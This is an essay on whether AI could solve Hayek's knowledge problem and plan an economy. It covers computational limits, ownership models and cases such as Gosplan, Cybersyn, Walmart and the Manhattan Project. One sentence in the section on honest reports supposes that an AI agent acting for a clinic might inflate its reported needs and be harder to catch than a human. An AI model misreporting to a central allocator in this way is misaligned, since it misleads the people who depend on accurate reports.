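If Hayek was right, a network could be better at science than any person and still be bad at deciding which of two hospitals should get a spare generator tonight. Hayek also wrote that even a single mind that knew everything about a small economy would have to attach a number, in effect a price, to each scarce resource and adjust its plans by those numbers, as Kantorovich's planner does with shadow prices.

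Later economists proved part of what Hayek claimed. According to Truth on the Market's *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* (2023), Mount and Reiter showed in 1974 that no arrangement can reach efficient outcomes with less information than competitive markets use, and Jordan showed in 1982 that no other arrangement can do so with as little. Because these theorems concern how much people have to communicate, they are a strong argument against a planning office that relies on the post, but a weaker one against a network that can send far more information than it needs.

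A central planner faces three separate obstacles. It has to collect the knowledge, compute a plan from it, and get honest reports from people who may gain by lying.

### Collecting what people know

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI is changing what information a centre can collect. They point out that machines can read old paper records, learn skills from transcripts of experienced workers, and find patterns that no person could list, such as signs of fraud. A local shopkeeper might once have known better than a distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but head office may now be able to learn more from sales data than the shopkeeper knows.

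Some of this knowledge was tacit, meaning that people used it without having put it into words or data. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, accepts that AI makes more of it available but argues that data are not the same as knowledge, and that prediction is not the same as discovery. Some facts don't exist until somebody acts. For example, nobody can look up how many people will buy a new kind of bicycle before those people have seen it and decided.

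Discovery by trial does not strictly require separate owners. A central planner could order one factory to build the bicycle and ten shops to sell it. But a planner will tend to try the ideas it already thinks promising, whereas in a market somebody who believes the experts are wrong can risk their own money on an idea everyone else has rejected. A planner could reserve some resources for ideas it expected to fail, but it would have to choose which ones.

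### Computing the plan

Lange came to think computers had settled the matter. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, he wrote that an electronic computer could solve the planner's equations in less than a second. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, explains why the task is much larger than Lange thought.

Shalizi considered a planner of Kantorovich's kind, which looks for the most valuable set of goods that the available resources can produce. With the best methods he knew of, the number of arithmetical steps was roughly proportional to

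(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε),

where n is the number of quantities the planner has to choose, m is the number of limits it must respect, and ε is the error it will tolerate. If the number of limits grows in line with n, the work grows as n^3.5. A plan with a thousand times as many quantities then takes 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion, times as long.

The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. In 2012, a good program could solve a problem of that size in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and Shalizi generously assumed it would take one second. But a winter coat in Moscow is no use to somebody in Smolensk, so a plan has to treat the same product in different places as different goods. With only 1,000 places, the planner has to choose 12 billion quantities, and the calculation takes about a thousand years. Accepting a rougher plan would hardly help. The calculation time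 depends on the logarithm of the allowed error, so allowing an error of 10% instead of 1% only halves it. Computing only the prices and letting managers do the rest wouldn't help either, since every known method of finding the prices took as long as finding the plan.

The computer scientist Paul Cockshott, who defends planning, described a much faster calculation. In a follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi replied that Cockshott's method only adds up the inputs a given plan requires. Somebody must already have decided how much of everything to make and chosen one way to make each thing. One of Cockshott's papers, *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, explicitly leaves aside how the planners arrive at their targets.

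Shalizi's thousand years depends heavily on the exponent, as these figures show:

| How the work grows | Time for 12 billion quantities, if 12 million take one second |
|---|---|
| As n^3.5 (the best guarantee Shalizi cited in 2012) | About 1,000 years |
| As n^2.5 | About a year |
| As n | About 17 minutes |

Shalizi knew of no method whose number of steps grew only in proportion to n, saw no good reason to expect one, and thought slower growth than that was impossible. A system much better than people at mathematics might improve on the known methods, and it could use far more hardware than a desktop computer. The estimate is therefore strong evidence against Lange's "less than a second" but weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do.

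Fixed costs make the problem worse. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew, fuel and a runway however few passengers it carries, so a planner can't trade half a flight for something else. Shalizi knew of no general method that handles fixed costs well. But they also undermine the theorems that markets reach the best outcome, and a planner meant to replace markets would only have to do better than real ones. Shalizi agreed that planning works when the data are good, the goal is clear and the problem is small enough, and that larger problems will become manageable as computers improve.

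A planner could also divide the problem among many processors and have each work mostly independently. Shalizi observed that each processor would then be very much like a firm, and that the processors could use prices to partly account for one another. A networked intelligence with a single owner might therefore run something like a market inside itself. It would be one system for the purpose of decision rights, but it would not have a single plan.

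Kantorovich's method also requires someone to decide the relative value of each good. Shalizi considered letting citizens vote on short summaries of rival plans, but planners would still have to fill in millions of details, and those details also favour some people's wishes over others'.

### Getting honest reports

Suppose three clinics each need 20 doses of a vaccine, and a planner has 45 doses to share in proportion to the need each clinic reports. If all three are honest, each gets 15. If one claims to need 40, it gets 22.5 and the others get 11.25 each. If all three claim 40, each gets 15 again, but the planner now calculates a shortage of 75 doses instead of 15 and may build an unnecessary vaccine factory.

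Shalizi thought that mathematics had no good way of dealing with such lies. But economists have designed payments that make honest reporting the best strategy in some settings, by charging each participant for the effect of its report on the others. A network could also compare the clinics' claims with patient records. As Zou warns, such checking can turn into surveillance, and people who know what the planner measures will learn to score well on it.

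The difficulty would partly disappear if machines did the reporting. A copy of the planner that shared its goals would have no reason to exaggerate, but an AI agent working for the clinic would have the same reason to lie as a human manager and might be harder to catch.

### When headquarters should own everything

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig modeled part of this dispute mathematically, building on the property rights theory of the firm, in which ownership matters because no contract can cover everything. An owner can leave a bad deal and keep the assets, which affects how much work each party is willing to put in beforehand.

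The model has a headquarters and two managers, who might each run a café for a franchise. The three parties first agree who will own the cafés. Each then invests effort that no contract can specify, such as a manager learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they share the proceeds by a rule called the Shapley value, under which each party receives what it adds to the group, averaged over every order in which the parties could have joined.

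Two numbers describe the technology. The coordination gain, λ ≥ 1, is the factor by which extra effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both cafés together. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of the extra output that a manager could still produce without headquarters.

Let v be the extra output from one more unit of a manager's effort when that manager works with headquarters and only one café. There are six orders in which the three parties could join. In two of them the manager comes last and completes the group, and who owns the cafés makes no difference to this part of the reward. In one, the manager comes second, straight after headquarters. In the other three, the manager arrives before headquarters and has to manage alone. Apart from the part that is always the same, the reward for one more unit of effort is therefore

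- λv/6 if headquarters owns both cafés, because a manager without a café can produce nothing alone;
- v/6 + αv/2 if each manager owns a café.

Central ownership gives managers the stronger incentive if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α. It always gives headquarters a stronger incentive, so when λ exceeds 1 + 3α, central ownership is sure to produce more in total. For example, if a manager could produce 30% as much alone, coordination would have to make effort more than 1.9 times as productive to meet this condition.

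Hayek's argument concerns tacit knowledge, which the model can represent by supposing that a café is useless without knowledge only its manager has. Headquarters then gains nothing by holding the second café while it bargains with the first manager, so λ drops out and the managers' reward under central ownership falls to v/6. Local ownership is then always better. If AI can put the manager's knowledge into a form that headquarters can own, λ returns and the earlier condition applies.

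There is also a limit on how much headquarters can take in. Let there be N cafés, of which headquarters can process only K. Assuming that the managers are alike, central ownership is sure to win if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With N = 2 and K = 2, this is 1 + 3α again. With ten cafés and α = 0.3, the threshold falls quickly as headquarters' capacity grows:

| Cafés headquarters can process (K) | Coordination gain (λ) above which central ownership is sure to win |
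|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.4 |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Central ownership may also be better below the threshold, for instance if headquarters' effort matters much more than the managers'.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conclude that transformative AI, by which they mean systems that can do all the cognitive work people do, would make decision-making significantly more centralised. They find early support in American retailing, where the four largest firms' share rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. However, most of that rise came before modern AI, and it could have other causes, such as mergers.

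The model is less informative about a superintelligence than about a company. Its main argument for local ownership is that people work harder to improve what they own. A network of obedient machines might not need this incentive, in which case ownership would hardly affect its output. The model also assumes that everyone wants more output, and does not cover who should decide what kind of output to produce.

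### Knowledge that travels outwards

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb objects that knowledge could also move in the other direction. He points out that in a franchise, headquarters staff hold much of the tacit knowledge, including an understanding of marketing and supply chains, and the franchise manual already covers many local decisions. If AI gave a restaurant owner head-office skills such as forecasting demand and managing stock, the owner might no longer need the franchise. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well in an innovation challenge as teams without it.

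In the model, this amounts to a rise in α. With ten cafés and a headquarters that can process all of them, raising α from 0.3 to 0.9 lifts the threshold from 1.4 to 2.1, and at the maximum α of 1 the threshold is still only 2.2. So if coordination multiplied the value of effort by more than 2.2, central ownership would still be better, however capable the managers became. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig similarly say that strong interdependence favours the centre even if knowledge flows both ways.

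Goldfarb's better reply is the example of online platforms such as Shopify, which give small sellers payment and logistics tools without owning their businesses. If a platform can provide most of the gains from coordination, central ownership adds little. The platform's owner may still have a great deal of power over the sellers, such as the power to change their fees. Goldfarb also assumes that many people will have access to powerful AI, and that access depends on regulation and on competition among developers.

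Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recognise other limits. AI systems may do badly with unusual personal tastes and in rare cases, on which there is little data. Signals take time to travel, so a trading program near the stock exchange can react sooner than one far away, and a rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth. Laws can break up large companies, restrict the sharing of data or require a licensed person to decide, and people may prefer a human judge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of the technical limits to affect a smaller share of the economy as AI improves. The legal limits could last as long as people want them.

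Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, calls it "a very big if" whether AI could do all the computing and data collection that markets do. His main worry in Diplomatic Courier's *Would AI Enabled Communism Work* (2023) is that, even if AI could do this, the planner would have too much power. His example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Acemoglu argues that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain from the region as possible. Better knowledge would have made that policy more effective without changing the priorities behind it.

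Acemoglu also doubts that markets alone would keep information dispersed. A few companies develop the leading AI models, and a large share of humanity might eventually get its information from the same model. He therefore favours regulation to protect decentralisation, although Hayek's followers have usually cited Hayek against regulation.

### A simulated contest between planner and market

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a planner with two kinds of market in the same computer-generated economies, each with 150 industries, ten regions and 140 firms. The planner used demand data with an average error of about 3% to calculate how much each industry had to produce to supply both consumers and other industries. In the ordinary market, firms and prices adjusted to each other over ten rounds. The second market, called a "meta-market",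 had smoother prices and larger reserves.

A separate part of the program gave each result a score for loss, made up of eleven components such as unmet needs, inequality, poor quality, pollution and administrative cost. It repeated this with 25 different sets of weights. Lower losses are better:

| | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss in ten training economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
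| Average loss in five further economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Essential demand left unmet in a fuel crisis | 8% | 78% | 67% |

The planner beat the meta-market in every economy and with every set of weights. A search program then looked for combinations of cyberattacks, corruption, bad data and other problems that would make the planner lose, and found none. The planner also won in another hundred economies.

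Fernández Salguero explains why this is weak evidence about real planning. The program assigned firms to industries at random, so in a typical economy 61 of the 150 industries had no firm, and no firm could move into them. The planner could use the full table of which industries supply which others, while the firms did not have to buy their inputs. The planner also had a rule for protecting essential goods, which the markets lacked, and the program fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero. Running more economies could not remove these advantages, because the planner had them every time.

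The planner's calculation is also much closer to Cockshott's problem than to Shalizi's. It adds up the inputs needed to meet demand, using one fixed production method for each industry rather than choosing among several. The same kind of calculation took less than a hundredth of a second for 2,600 industries, but this shows only that the easy part of planning can be done quickly.

A separate test examined lying. Participants exaggerated their needs by between 15% and 140%, and the program fined those whose reports differed too much from an audit. The audit caught 91% of the exaggerations, and participants did worse on average than if they had told the truth. But they all exaggerated at the same time. In the vaccine example, no clinic gains when all three lie, so such a test can miss the temptation to lie while everyone else is honest. The test also assumes that the auditor already has a good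 estimate of the truth.

### If the network keeps changing the economy

A superintelligence might make its own planning harder by inventing things. Each new material or machine is another thing to allocate and may change the best use of everything else. If, as Hayek thought, economic problems come from change, an economy that changed faster would give a planner more of them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig briefly raise this possibility as a "red queen" scenario, in which machines create more situations for other machines to deal with, so planners must keep improving just to keep up.

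Their formula shows how this could happen. With ten cafés, α = 0.3 and a headquarters that can process two, the threshold was 6.8. If AI increased both headquarters' capacity and the number of things to coordinate a hundredfold, to 200 and 1,000, the threshold would fall only to 6.5. The result depends on whether capacity grows faster than the economy it has to cover. On Shalizi's estimate, it would have to grow much faster, because each doubling in the number of goods makes computing the optimal plan about eleven times as much work.

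There are also reasons to expect a central planner to keep up. An AI scientist's results would start out as data, unlike a shopkeeper's hunches, and its copies could share them almost at once. The planner might delay releasing inventions until it had worked out how to use them, provided no rival released them first. Most inventions affect only part of the economy, so the planner might revise a few thousand quantities and leave the rest alone.

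However, faster thinking would not speed up every kind of learning. A new variety of wheat still has to grow for a season in each kind of soil, and people may not know whether they like living in a new kind of house until they have spent a winter in it. The centre could collect these results as soon as they existed, but until then it would have to rely on forecasts or leave the decision to people who could respond as things happened.

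A complete plan therefore seems unlikely, but economies could still become much more centralised than they are today. A reader of the Cosmos Institute's blog compared an ant colony with a human body and thought AI could make the world more like the body. Neither has a central planner for everything, since individual cells do most of the body's work, but information is far more centralised in the body.

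A centre of this kind could set broad priorities without knowing every detail. It might give a tenth of all laboratory time to infectious disease without knowing each laboratory's latest findings, and let the laboratories, or the machines that ran them, choose between malaria and tuberculosis.

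## What planned economies, large companies and research programmes show

Hayek and his opponents argued about what a central planner could know in principle. Governments, retailers and research agencies have tried to direct large undertakings from the centre. None had a superintelligence, but their history helps to distinguish the decisions central planners can make themselves from those they only formally approve.

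### Material balances in the Soviet Union

Gregory writes in *The Dictator's Orders* that Stalin's government built its planned economy by trial and error from 1928, without a theoretical blueprint. The State Planning Commission (Gosplan) drew up the plans. Its main tool was the material balance, a two-sided account for a single product. Planners entered stocks, expected production and imports on one side, and everything that factories, households, the army and exporters would need on the other. If the two sides matched for every product, the plan was consistent.

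Suppose the planners are 10 tonnes short of steel. They can order 10 more tonnes, but if each tonne takes half a tonne of coal, the mines must also dig 5 more tonnes of coal. If the mines use a tenth of a tonne of steel for each tonne of coal, they need another half a tonne of steel, which takes more coal, and so on. The steelworks must eventually make

10 ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.1) = 10.53 tonnes.

A clerk can balance two products in a minute, but with hundreds, each correction upsets many other balances. Gosplan's staff had only a few months and did the sums by hand. They did not raise the prices of scarce goods to make users economise. Lin explains in *Material Balances* that they instead gave less to low-priority sectors, usually those that made consumer goods. Many of the planners' mistakes therefore left households with fewer goods.

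A plan that balanced could still be wasteful, as Mises had warned, because the balances did not show whether a cheaper material would do the same job.

### Who did the planning

Markevich and Gregory (2003), in *Soviet Planning Archives*, used formerly secret files to reconstruct how planning worked in the 1930s. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, decided how much to invest and set a few broad totals. For the last quarter of 1936, for example, it wanted industrial output to rise by 17.3% and the railways to load 91,000 wagons a day, and it set quantities of grain, sugar and vodka for the shops. It left nearly all other products to Gosplan, the state planning agency, which employed about 700 specialists, while each industrial ministry had between 1,000 and 8,000.

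With so few people at the centre, those who had to fulfil the plan did most of the planning. Factories drafted decrees for the branch administrations above them, which drafted decrees for the ministries, which did the same for Gosplan. Each superior then signed, usually after minor changes. Although Stalin could have anyone in this chain shot, he was often like the city council that approves a network's recommendations because it cannot write its own.

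Plans also arrived late. In 1937 most metalworks did not receive final approval of that year's plans until August or September. Many large textile firms around Moscow had not seen an annual plan for years. Factories worked from provisional agreements, which any superior could change. Early in 1933, after the government had approved a plan for distributing vehicles, the Politburo tripled Kazakhstan's allocation and reserved 90% of cars for the bodies that supervised farming, which made the plan useless. In 1946 the minister for the aircraft industry complained that it would be better to have one plan than to change it twenty times.

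Bargaining took up much of the remaining time. Lin describes how managers, expecting high targets, asked for more materials than they needed and understated what they could produce. Their superiors knew this and cut the requests. If a ministry cuts every request by a fifth, a factory that needs 100 tonnes of steel has to ask for 125. The commissar for heavy industry was dismayed to learn that his factories had met their production plans for years on 40 to 50% of the supplies they had requested. Unless they were using up hidden stocks, they must have been asking for at least twice what they needed. His head of supply explained that he would give one administration 100 units and another 90, then do the reverse the next quarter and see what happened.

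Settling a dispute properly took a lot of senior officials' time. In 1935 officials in the Gorky region wanted their timber target reduced from 25 million cubic metres to 23 million, because the forests were far from rivers and the region lacked horses. The chairman of Gosplan, the timber minister and the fuel commissioner all had to attend a meeting about it. They kept the target and gave the region 50 tractors. Thousands of such petitions arrived every quarter, so most got much less attention.

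Heavy industry did very well by the government's own measure, with steel output rising from 4.3 million tonnes in 1928 to 18.3 million in 1940. This is some evidence that a central government can move an economy towards a few broad priorities without planning the details. But the government also forced peasants off the land, took their grain and held down consumption, and millions starved. Markevich and Gregory found that ordinary planning hardly reflected what the leaders wanted for most other products. The leaders imposed their wishes by intervening afterwards, and officials at every level below them intervened too. One study found that the Politburo allocated vehicles for political reasons and ignored economic ones.

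### A computer network for the whole economy

By the 1960s several Soviet scientists hoped that computers could supply the information Gosplan lacked. The military computing specialist Anatoly Kitov proposed a network of underground computer centres that would serve the armed forces in wartime and the economy in peacetime. Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* reports that the armed forces did not want civilian work on their machines.

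Viktor Glushkov, who directed a cybernetics institute in Kyiv, had a larger plan, OGAS, the All-State Automated System. It would connect tens of thousands of computer centres and manage communications among hundreds of thousands of workers, factory managers and administrators, according to a passage from Benjamin Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016) quoted in MetaFilter's *su* (2016). Glushkov estimated that it would cost about 20 billion roubles over 15 years and expected it to save several times as much. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, warned in 1962 that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics could give the Soviet Union "a tremendous advantage", according to Gerovitch's *InterNyet* (2008).

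Glushkov presented OGAS to the Politburo on 1 October 1970. The Calvert Journal reports that Leonid Brezhnev, the general secretary, and Aleksei Kosygin, the premier, had promised their support but were away on state business, and that the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, used their absence to push through a counterproposal. Ministries went on building separate computer systems, many of which could not exchange data. Danny Reviews' *How Not to Network a Nation* quotes Peters as writing that OGAS went into "repose" and by 1989 had "slipped into history".

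Peters blames rivalry among Soviet institutions. e-flux's *How Not to Network a Nation* reprints part of the book's introduction, in which he contrasts them with the American researchers who built ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, with public money and a good deal of cooperation. The capitalists, he writes, "behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists". In a review of the book, also titled *How Not to Network a Nation*, Graham (2017) answers that this rivalry was part of the Soviet system and no reform could have removed it. People who cannot compete for money compete for prestige and influence, and a planned economy suffers more from this because it needs more cooperation than a market does.

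The archives of the 1930s support Graham to some extent. They show that ministries were already hiding their factories' plans from Gosplan, sometimes on grounds of national security, and OGAS would have exposed those plans. But the Soviet Union built computer networks for its armed forces from the 1950s, so rivalry did not always stop a project. A project could apparently succeed despite rivalry if the leaders badly wanted the result and the project did not threaten the ministries whose help it needed.

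OGAS shows that a ruling institution can refuse a planning system that might reduce its members' power. *A lost cyber utopia* (2020) quotes Gerovitch's remark that the scientists hoped to reform the government with a tool "whose uses the government itself defined". Because OGAS never ran, it cannot show whether computers would have planned the economy well.

### Chile's Cybersyn and the truckers' strike

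Chile built a small working system. Salvador Allende's socialist government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other important industrial firms by the end of 1971, and it soon had trouble managing them. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development corporation, asked the British management theorist Stafford Beer for help. Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, an extract adapted from the book *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), describes how they built the system with one shared mainframe computer and 400 telex machines, which sent typed messages over a network. The previous government had bought the telex machines but never installed them.

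The system was meant to let factories run themselves as far as possible. Engineers visited each plant and chose about five numbers to watch, such as energy use, raw materials and the share of workers absent. The plant sent its figures to the mainframe, where a program classified any unusual figure as a passing accident or the start of a trend. If the problem looked serious, the program warned the plant's manager, who had a fixed time to deal with it. It alerted the next level up only if the manager failed to do so. Beer also wanted workers to help build the model of their own factory, because they knew it best.

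The system fell well short of this in practice, as Medina found from interviews with the people involved. Factories sent data once a day, and the team had to keep reminding them to do it. The head of the Chilean programming team recalled that his office sent results straight to headquarters without telling the factory managers, which removed the design's protection for the managers' independence. An economic simulator never got past the experimental stage, and the seven-chair operations room never went into service.

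The telex network proved the most useful part. In October 1972 a strike by truck owners threatened to cut off supplies and bring down the government. Flores set up an emergency centre with 20 telex machines, which received about 2,000 messages a day from all over the country about which roads were open, where there was fuel, and which places were running short. An energy official said afterwards that the network had helped the government use 200 loyal trucks to counter a strike by 40,000 truckers. The strike failed to topple Allende, who later made Flores economics minister.

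This success came mainly from people at the centre, who read the messages and decided where to send the trucks, rather than from automatic planning. For a few weeks they had a clear goal, which was to keep essential goods moving. After the strike, the government continued to get better reports. It received a daily summary of production, transport and shortages that was only a few days old, whereas its earlier statistics had taken six months. But the summary could not bring down inflation, raise the price of copper or restore the foreign credit that the United States had helped to cut off. During a second strike in August 1973, the government could again use the network to find open roads, but it could not use it to stop opponents from attacking the vehicles on them. The armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September.

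Beer feared that an old kind of government could turn the parts of his system into instruments of oppression. The repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa did invite him to build something similar.

### Mrs. Fields and Walmart

Some companies have centralised far more successfully. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's clearest early example is Mrs. Fields, an American chain of cookie shops. In the 1980s its head office installed an expert system, a program that applied rules its designers had written down. The program used live forecasts of customer numbers to generate instructions for each shop on when to mix dough and bake, which varieties to promote, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. The co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's job was to carry out the plan, "not to plan".

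Such a system suits selling cookies because every shop sells nearly the same things, a bad batch costs a few dollars, and sales show within hours whether a forecast was right. But the system did not decide how many shops to open, and its good decisions about dough could not make up for the company's decision to expand too quickly. The company closed many shops and reported a loss in 1988, and its lenders later took control.

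Walmart centralised on a much larger scale. In 1987 it linked its shops by satellite to its headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, where staff could then see sales of each product at each shop. By 1991 its Retail Link system was generating each shop's replenishment orders and sharing sales data with suppliers. Managers in Bentonville chose which products each shop would stock and how much of each.

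A simple rule shows how an order can do without a local manager:

order more when stock falls to (daily sales × days until delivery) + reserve.

If a shop sells 12 tubes of toothpaste a day, delivery takes 3 days and the company wants 10 in reserve, the computer orders more when 46 tubes are left. If sales rise to 20 a day, it orders when 70 are left. A manager might still do better by knowing that a nearby campsite opens on Friday, though after a few summers the sales records would show the seasonal rise too.

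Walmart's annual sales grew from about $16 billion in the year it opened the satellite network to $165 billion in its 2000 financial year. Central replenishment was one of several reasons, along with low wages, large shops and hard bargaining with suppliers. Independent retailers lost market share over the same period. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite a report that American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter by 2017.

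Walmart had two advantages over Gosplan that set it apart from a planned economy, despite its size. Its most important data came from tills, which record what customers have bought, whereas Gosplan relied on requests from managers who wanted more steel. Walmart also bought and sold at market prices, so it did not have to work out prices for the whole economy. Customers could shop elsewhere if Walmart misjudged what they wanted, so they kept much of their influence over priorities even as shop managers lost theirs.

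### Bernal and Polanyi on planning science

Research is harder to direct than shops or steelworks, which mostly repeat known tasks, because nobody knows in advance which projects will succeed. The British crystallographer J. D. Bernal still thought that society could plan it. In *The Social Function of Science* (1939), he estimated that Britain spent about 0.1% of its national income on research, against 0.6% in the United States and 0.8% in the Soviet Union. He complained that scientists duplicated one another's work, that journals distributed results badly, and that too much research was chosen for profit or war. Bernal, a Marxist who admired Soviet science, wanted much more funding for research and a deliberate effort to direct it towards human needs such as food and health. He accepted that any plan would have to be flexible, since discoveries would keep changing it.

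Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist and philosopher, became Bernal's best-known opponent. His essay *The Republic of Science* (1962) compares scientists to people putting together an enormous jigsaw puzzle. If each person worked alone on a separate copy, having more people would help little. They do best when they work on one puzzle in sight of each other, so that whenever someone fits a piece, the others can look for the next step it makes possible. If they had to wait for instructions from a single leader, they could achieve hardly more than the leader could alone.

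Someone must still decide who gets money and laboratories. Polanyi left this to scientific opinion. Each scientist can judge work in neighbouring fields, and these areas overlap enough to cover all of science. He knew this could go wrong. Leading scientists had rejected his own theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces, and it took decades to be accepted. He still thought science needed such discipline to keep out nonsense.

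Bernal and Polanyi were partly talking about different decisions. Bernal's arguments were strongest on how much a society should spend and which needs it should not overlook, and Polanyi's on which experiment to try next. A government can decide to spend more on tuberculosis without telling a bacteriologist which experiments to run. The two men clashed over decisions between these levels, such as whether the best way to help tuberculosis patients is to study the disease or to let a chemist follow an interest in soil fungi.

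### The Manhattan Project

The American programme to build an atomic bomb is the favourite example among people who want to plan research. It cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945 and employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak. The army ran it from 1942 under General Leslie Groves, with a single goal and priority access to scarce materials.

Nobody knew how best to obtain the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, so in 1942 the project's scientific leaders recommended pursuing several methods at once. These are the ones that Groves took to full-scale plants:

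| Method | Cost to the end of 1945 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | $512m | Partly enriched uranium for the electromagnetic plant |
| Electromagnetic separation | $478m | Finished enriching the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb |
| Thermal diffusion | $16m | Slightly enriched uranium for the other plants |
| Reactors at Hanford | $390m | Plutonium for the first test and the Nagasaki bomb |

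If four methods each have an even chance of working, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. A planner who funds only one fails half the time. Parallel funding is wasteful if money is the main concern, but the Americans feared that Germany would get the bomb first. It also helped that all the methods had to pass the same test, which was whether a plant produced material that a bomb could use.

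In 1944 physicists at Los Alamos found that their simplest bomb design, which fired one piece of material into another, would not work with plutonium made in reactors. Within weeks the director, Robert Oppenheimer, reorganised the laboratory around a harder design that used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. The design worked at its first test, on 16 July 1945.

The Manhattan Project also partly supports Polanyi's side. It depended on the discovery of nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, which Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann made while investigating what neutrons do to uranium, without any planner having asked them for a bomb. Polanyi recalled that neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of a practical use for the theory of relativity when asked on a BBC radio programme in January 1945. The project's leaders also did not find the best technology for enriching uranium. They dropped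 the gas centrifuge early on, and it later became the standard method.

The scientists who designed the atomic bomb did not get to decide how it was used. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use it on Japan unless he had published the terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. Truman probably never saw the petition. The officials who made the decision could not have built the weapon, but they controlled the army, the aircraft and the money. Experts who far surpassed their employers thus took over design but did not set priorities, although no scientist at Los Alamos was nearly as superior to a general as a superintelligence would be.

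### Lysenko and Soviet genetics

Soviet agriculture is the opposite case. After forced collectivisation, the government needed more grain quickly. In 1931 it demanded new varieties in about four years, although breeders usually took ten or more. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, doubted this was possible. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist from a peasant family, promised to do it even faster.

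Lysenko had made his name with a method of chilling and moistening seeds so that farmers could sow winter wheat in spring. The effect was real and already known, but he exaggerated its value and relied on farm questionnaires instead of properly controlled trials. He also claimed that plants could pass on changes they acquired during their lives, and he denied that genes existed. Stalin supported him. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. At a meeting of the Soviet agricultural academy in August 1948, Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had approved his report, which Stalin had personally edited. Universities stopped teaching genetics, and many geneticists lost their jobs. Lysenko kept much of his power until Nikita Khrushchev fell in 1964.

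The losses were practical as well as theoretical. American breeders used genetics to produce hybrid maize, which yielded much more than older varieties, and by the 1950s nearly all American maize farmers grew it. Lysenko opposed the inbreeding needed to produce hybrid maize and delayed its use in the Soviet Union for years.

Stalin's goal was as measurable as Groves's, since anyone can weigh a harvest. He failed because of how he chose among methods. Groves paid for rival methods and compared their output, while Stalin let one side silence the other before fair trials could show which was right. The Soviet government tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, a year after it banned genetics. Spies had helped it copy the American plutonium design, and a physicist who got the theory wrong could not have hidden the error at the test.

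### ARPA's programme managers

The United States set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. The agency, now called DARPA, spends about $4 billion a year. It has few laboratories of its own. It hires about 100 programme managers, mostly for three to five years, gives each a field and a budget, and lets them choose problems and pay universities and companies to work on them. A manager can stop a project that is going badly. In the 1970s the director George Heilmeier began asking every manager what they were trying to do, who would care if they succeeded, and what tests along the way would show progress.

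ARPANET began in 1966 with Robert Taylor, who ran ARPA's computing office. He had three terminals in his room, each connected to a different computer he funded, and none of the computers could communicate with the others. He proposed to his director, Charles Herzfeld, that the agency link them, and left about 20 minutes later with a million dollars. The first connection, between Los Angeles and Stanford, was made on 29 October 1969, according to Gizmodo.

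Less than a year later, Glushkov asked the Politburo for a network that would have changed how every ministry worked. Taylor needed help from only a few laboratories, which his office already funded. He could start with four computers and expand if they proved useful. He also did not have to know what the network would be for. He wanted researchers to share machines, but they soon began sending each other messages, and a 1973 study found that email made up about three-quarters of the traffic.

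The method often fails. Between 1983 and 1993 the agency spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing, which was supposed to produce self-driving military vehicles and a computerised co-pilot for fighter aircraft. The programme funded useful work on chips and software but came nowhere near the machine intelligence its founders had described. The agency can withstand such failures because no single manager controls a whole field, and researchers turned down by one manager can apply to another or to a different agency.

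### What a fixed goal can and cannot do

These cases suggest that a centre does best when it has one goal and can soon tell whether it is succeeding, and worst when it has to choose among goals or theories whose value nobody yet knows. But a measurable goal can mislead. P2P Foundation's *Soviet Central Planning* repeats a popular story about Soviet nail factories, which made tiny nails when the plan counted nails and enormous ones when it counted tonnes. The story may be only a joke, but the archives show that planners judged factories mainly by gross output and tried to correct for quality only when it became a serious problem.

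A clear goal cannot make up for missing knowledge. In December 1971 President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, which authorised about $1.6 billion over three years. Its supporters compared curing cancer to landing on the moon, but scientists in 1971 understood far less about cancer than the Manhattan Project's physicists had understood about fission. The American death rate from cancer rose until 1991, though smoking explains much of the rise, so the death rate is not a fair measure of the research. The money paid for basic biology that helped patients decades later, often in ways nobody had planned.

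ARPA is a partial exception, since its managers have done well with goals that were vague at the start. They did so by dividing the decisions among many people and letting each abandon a mistake. The centre therefore decided how much to spend and on which broad fields, but made few of the detailed choices.

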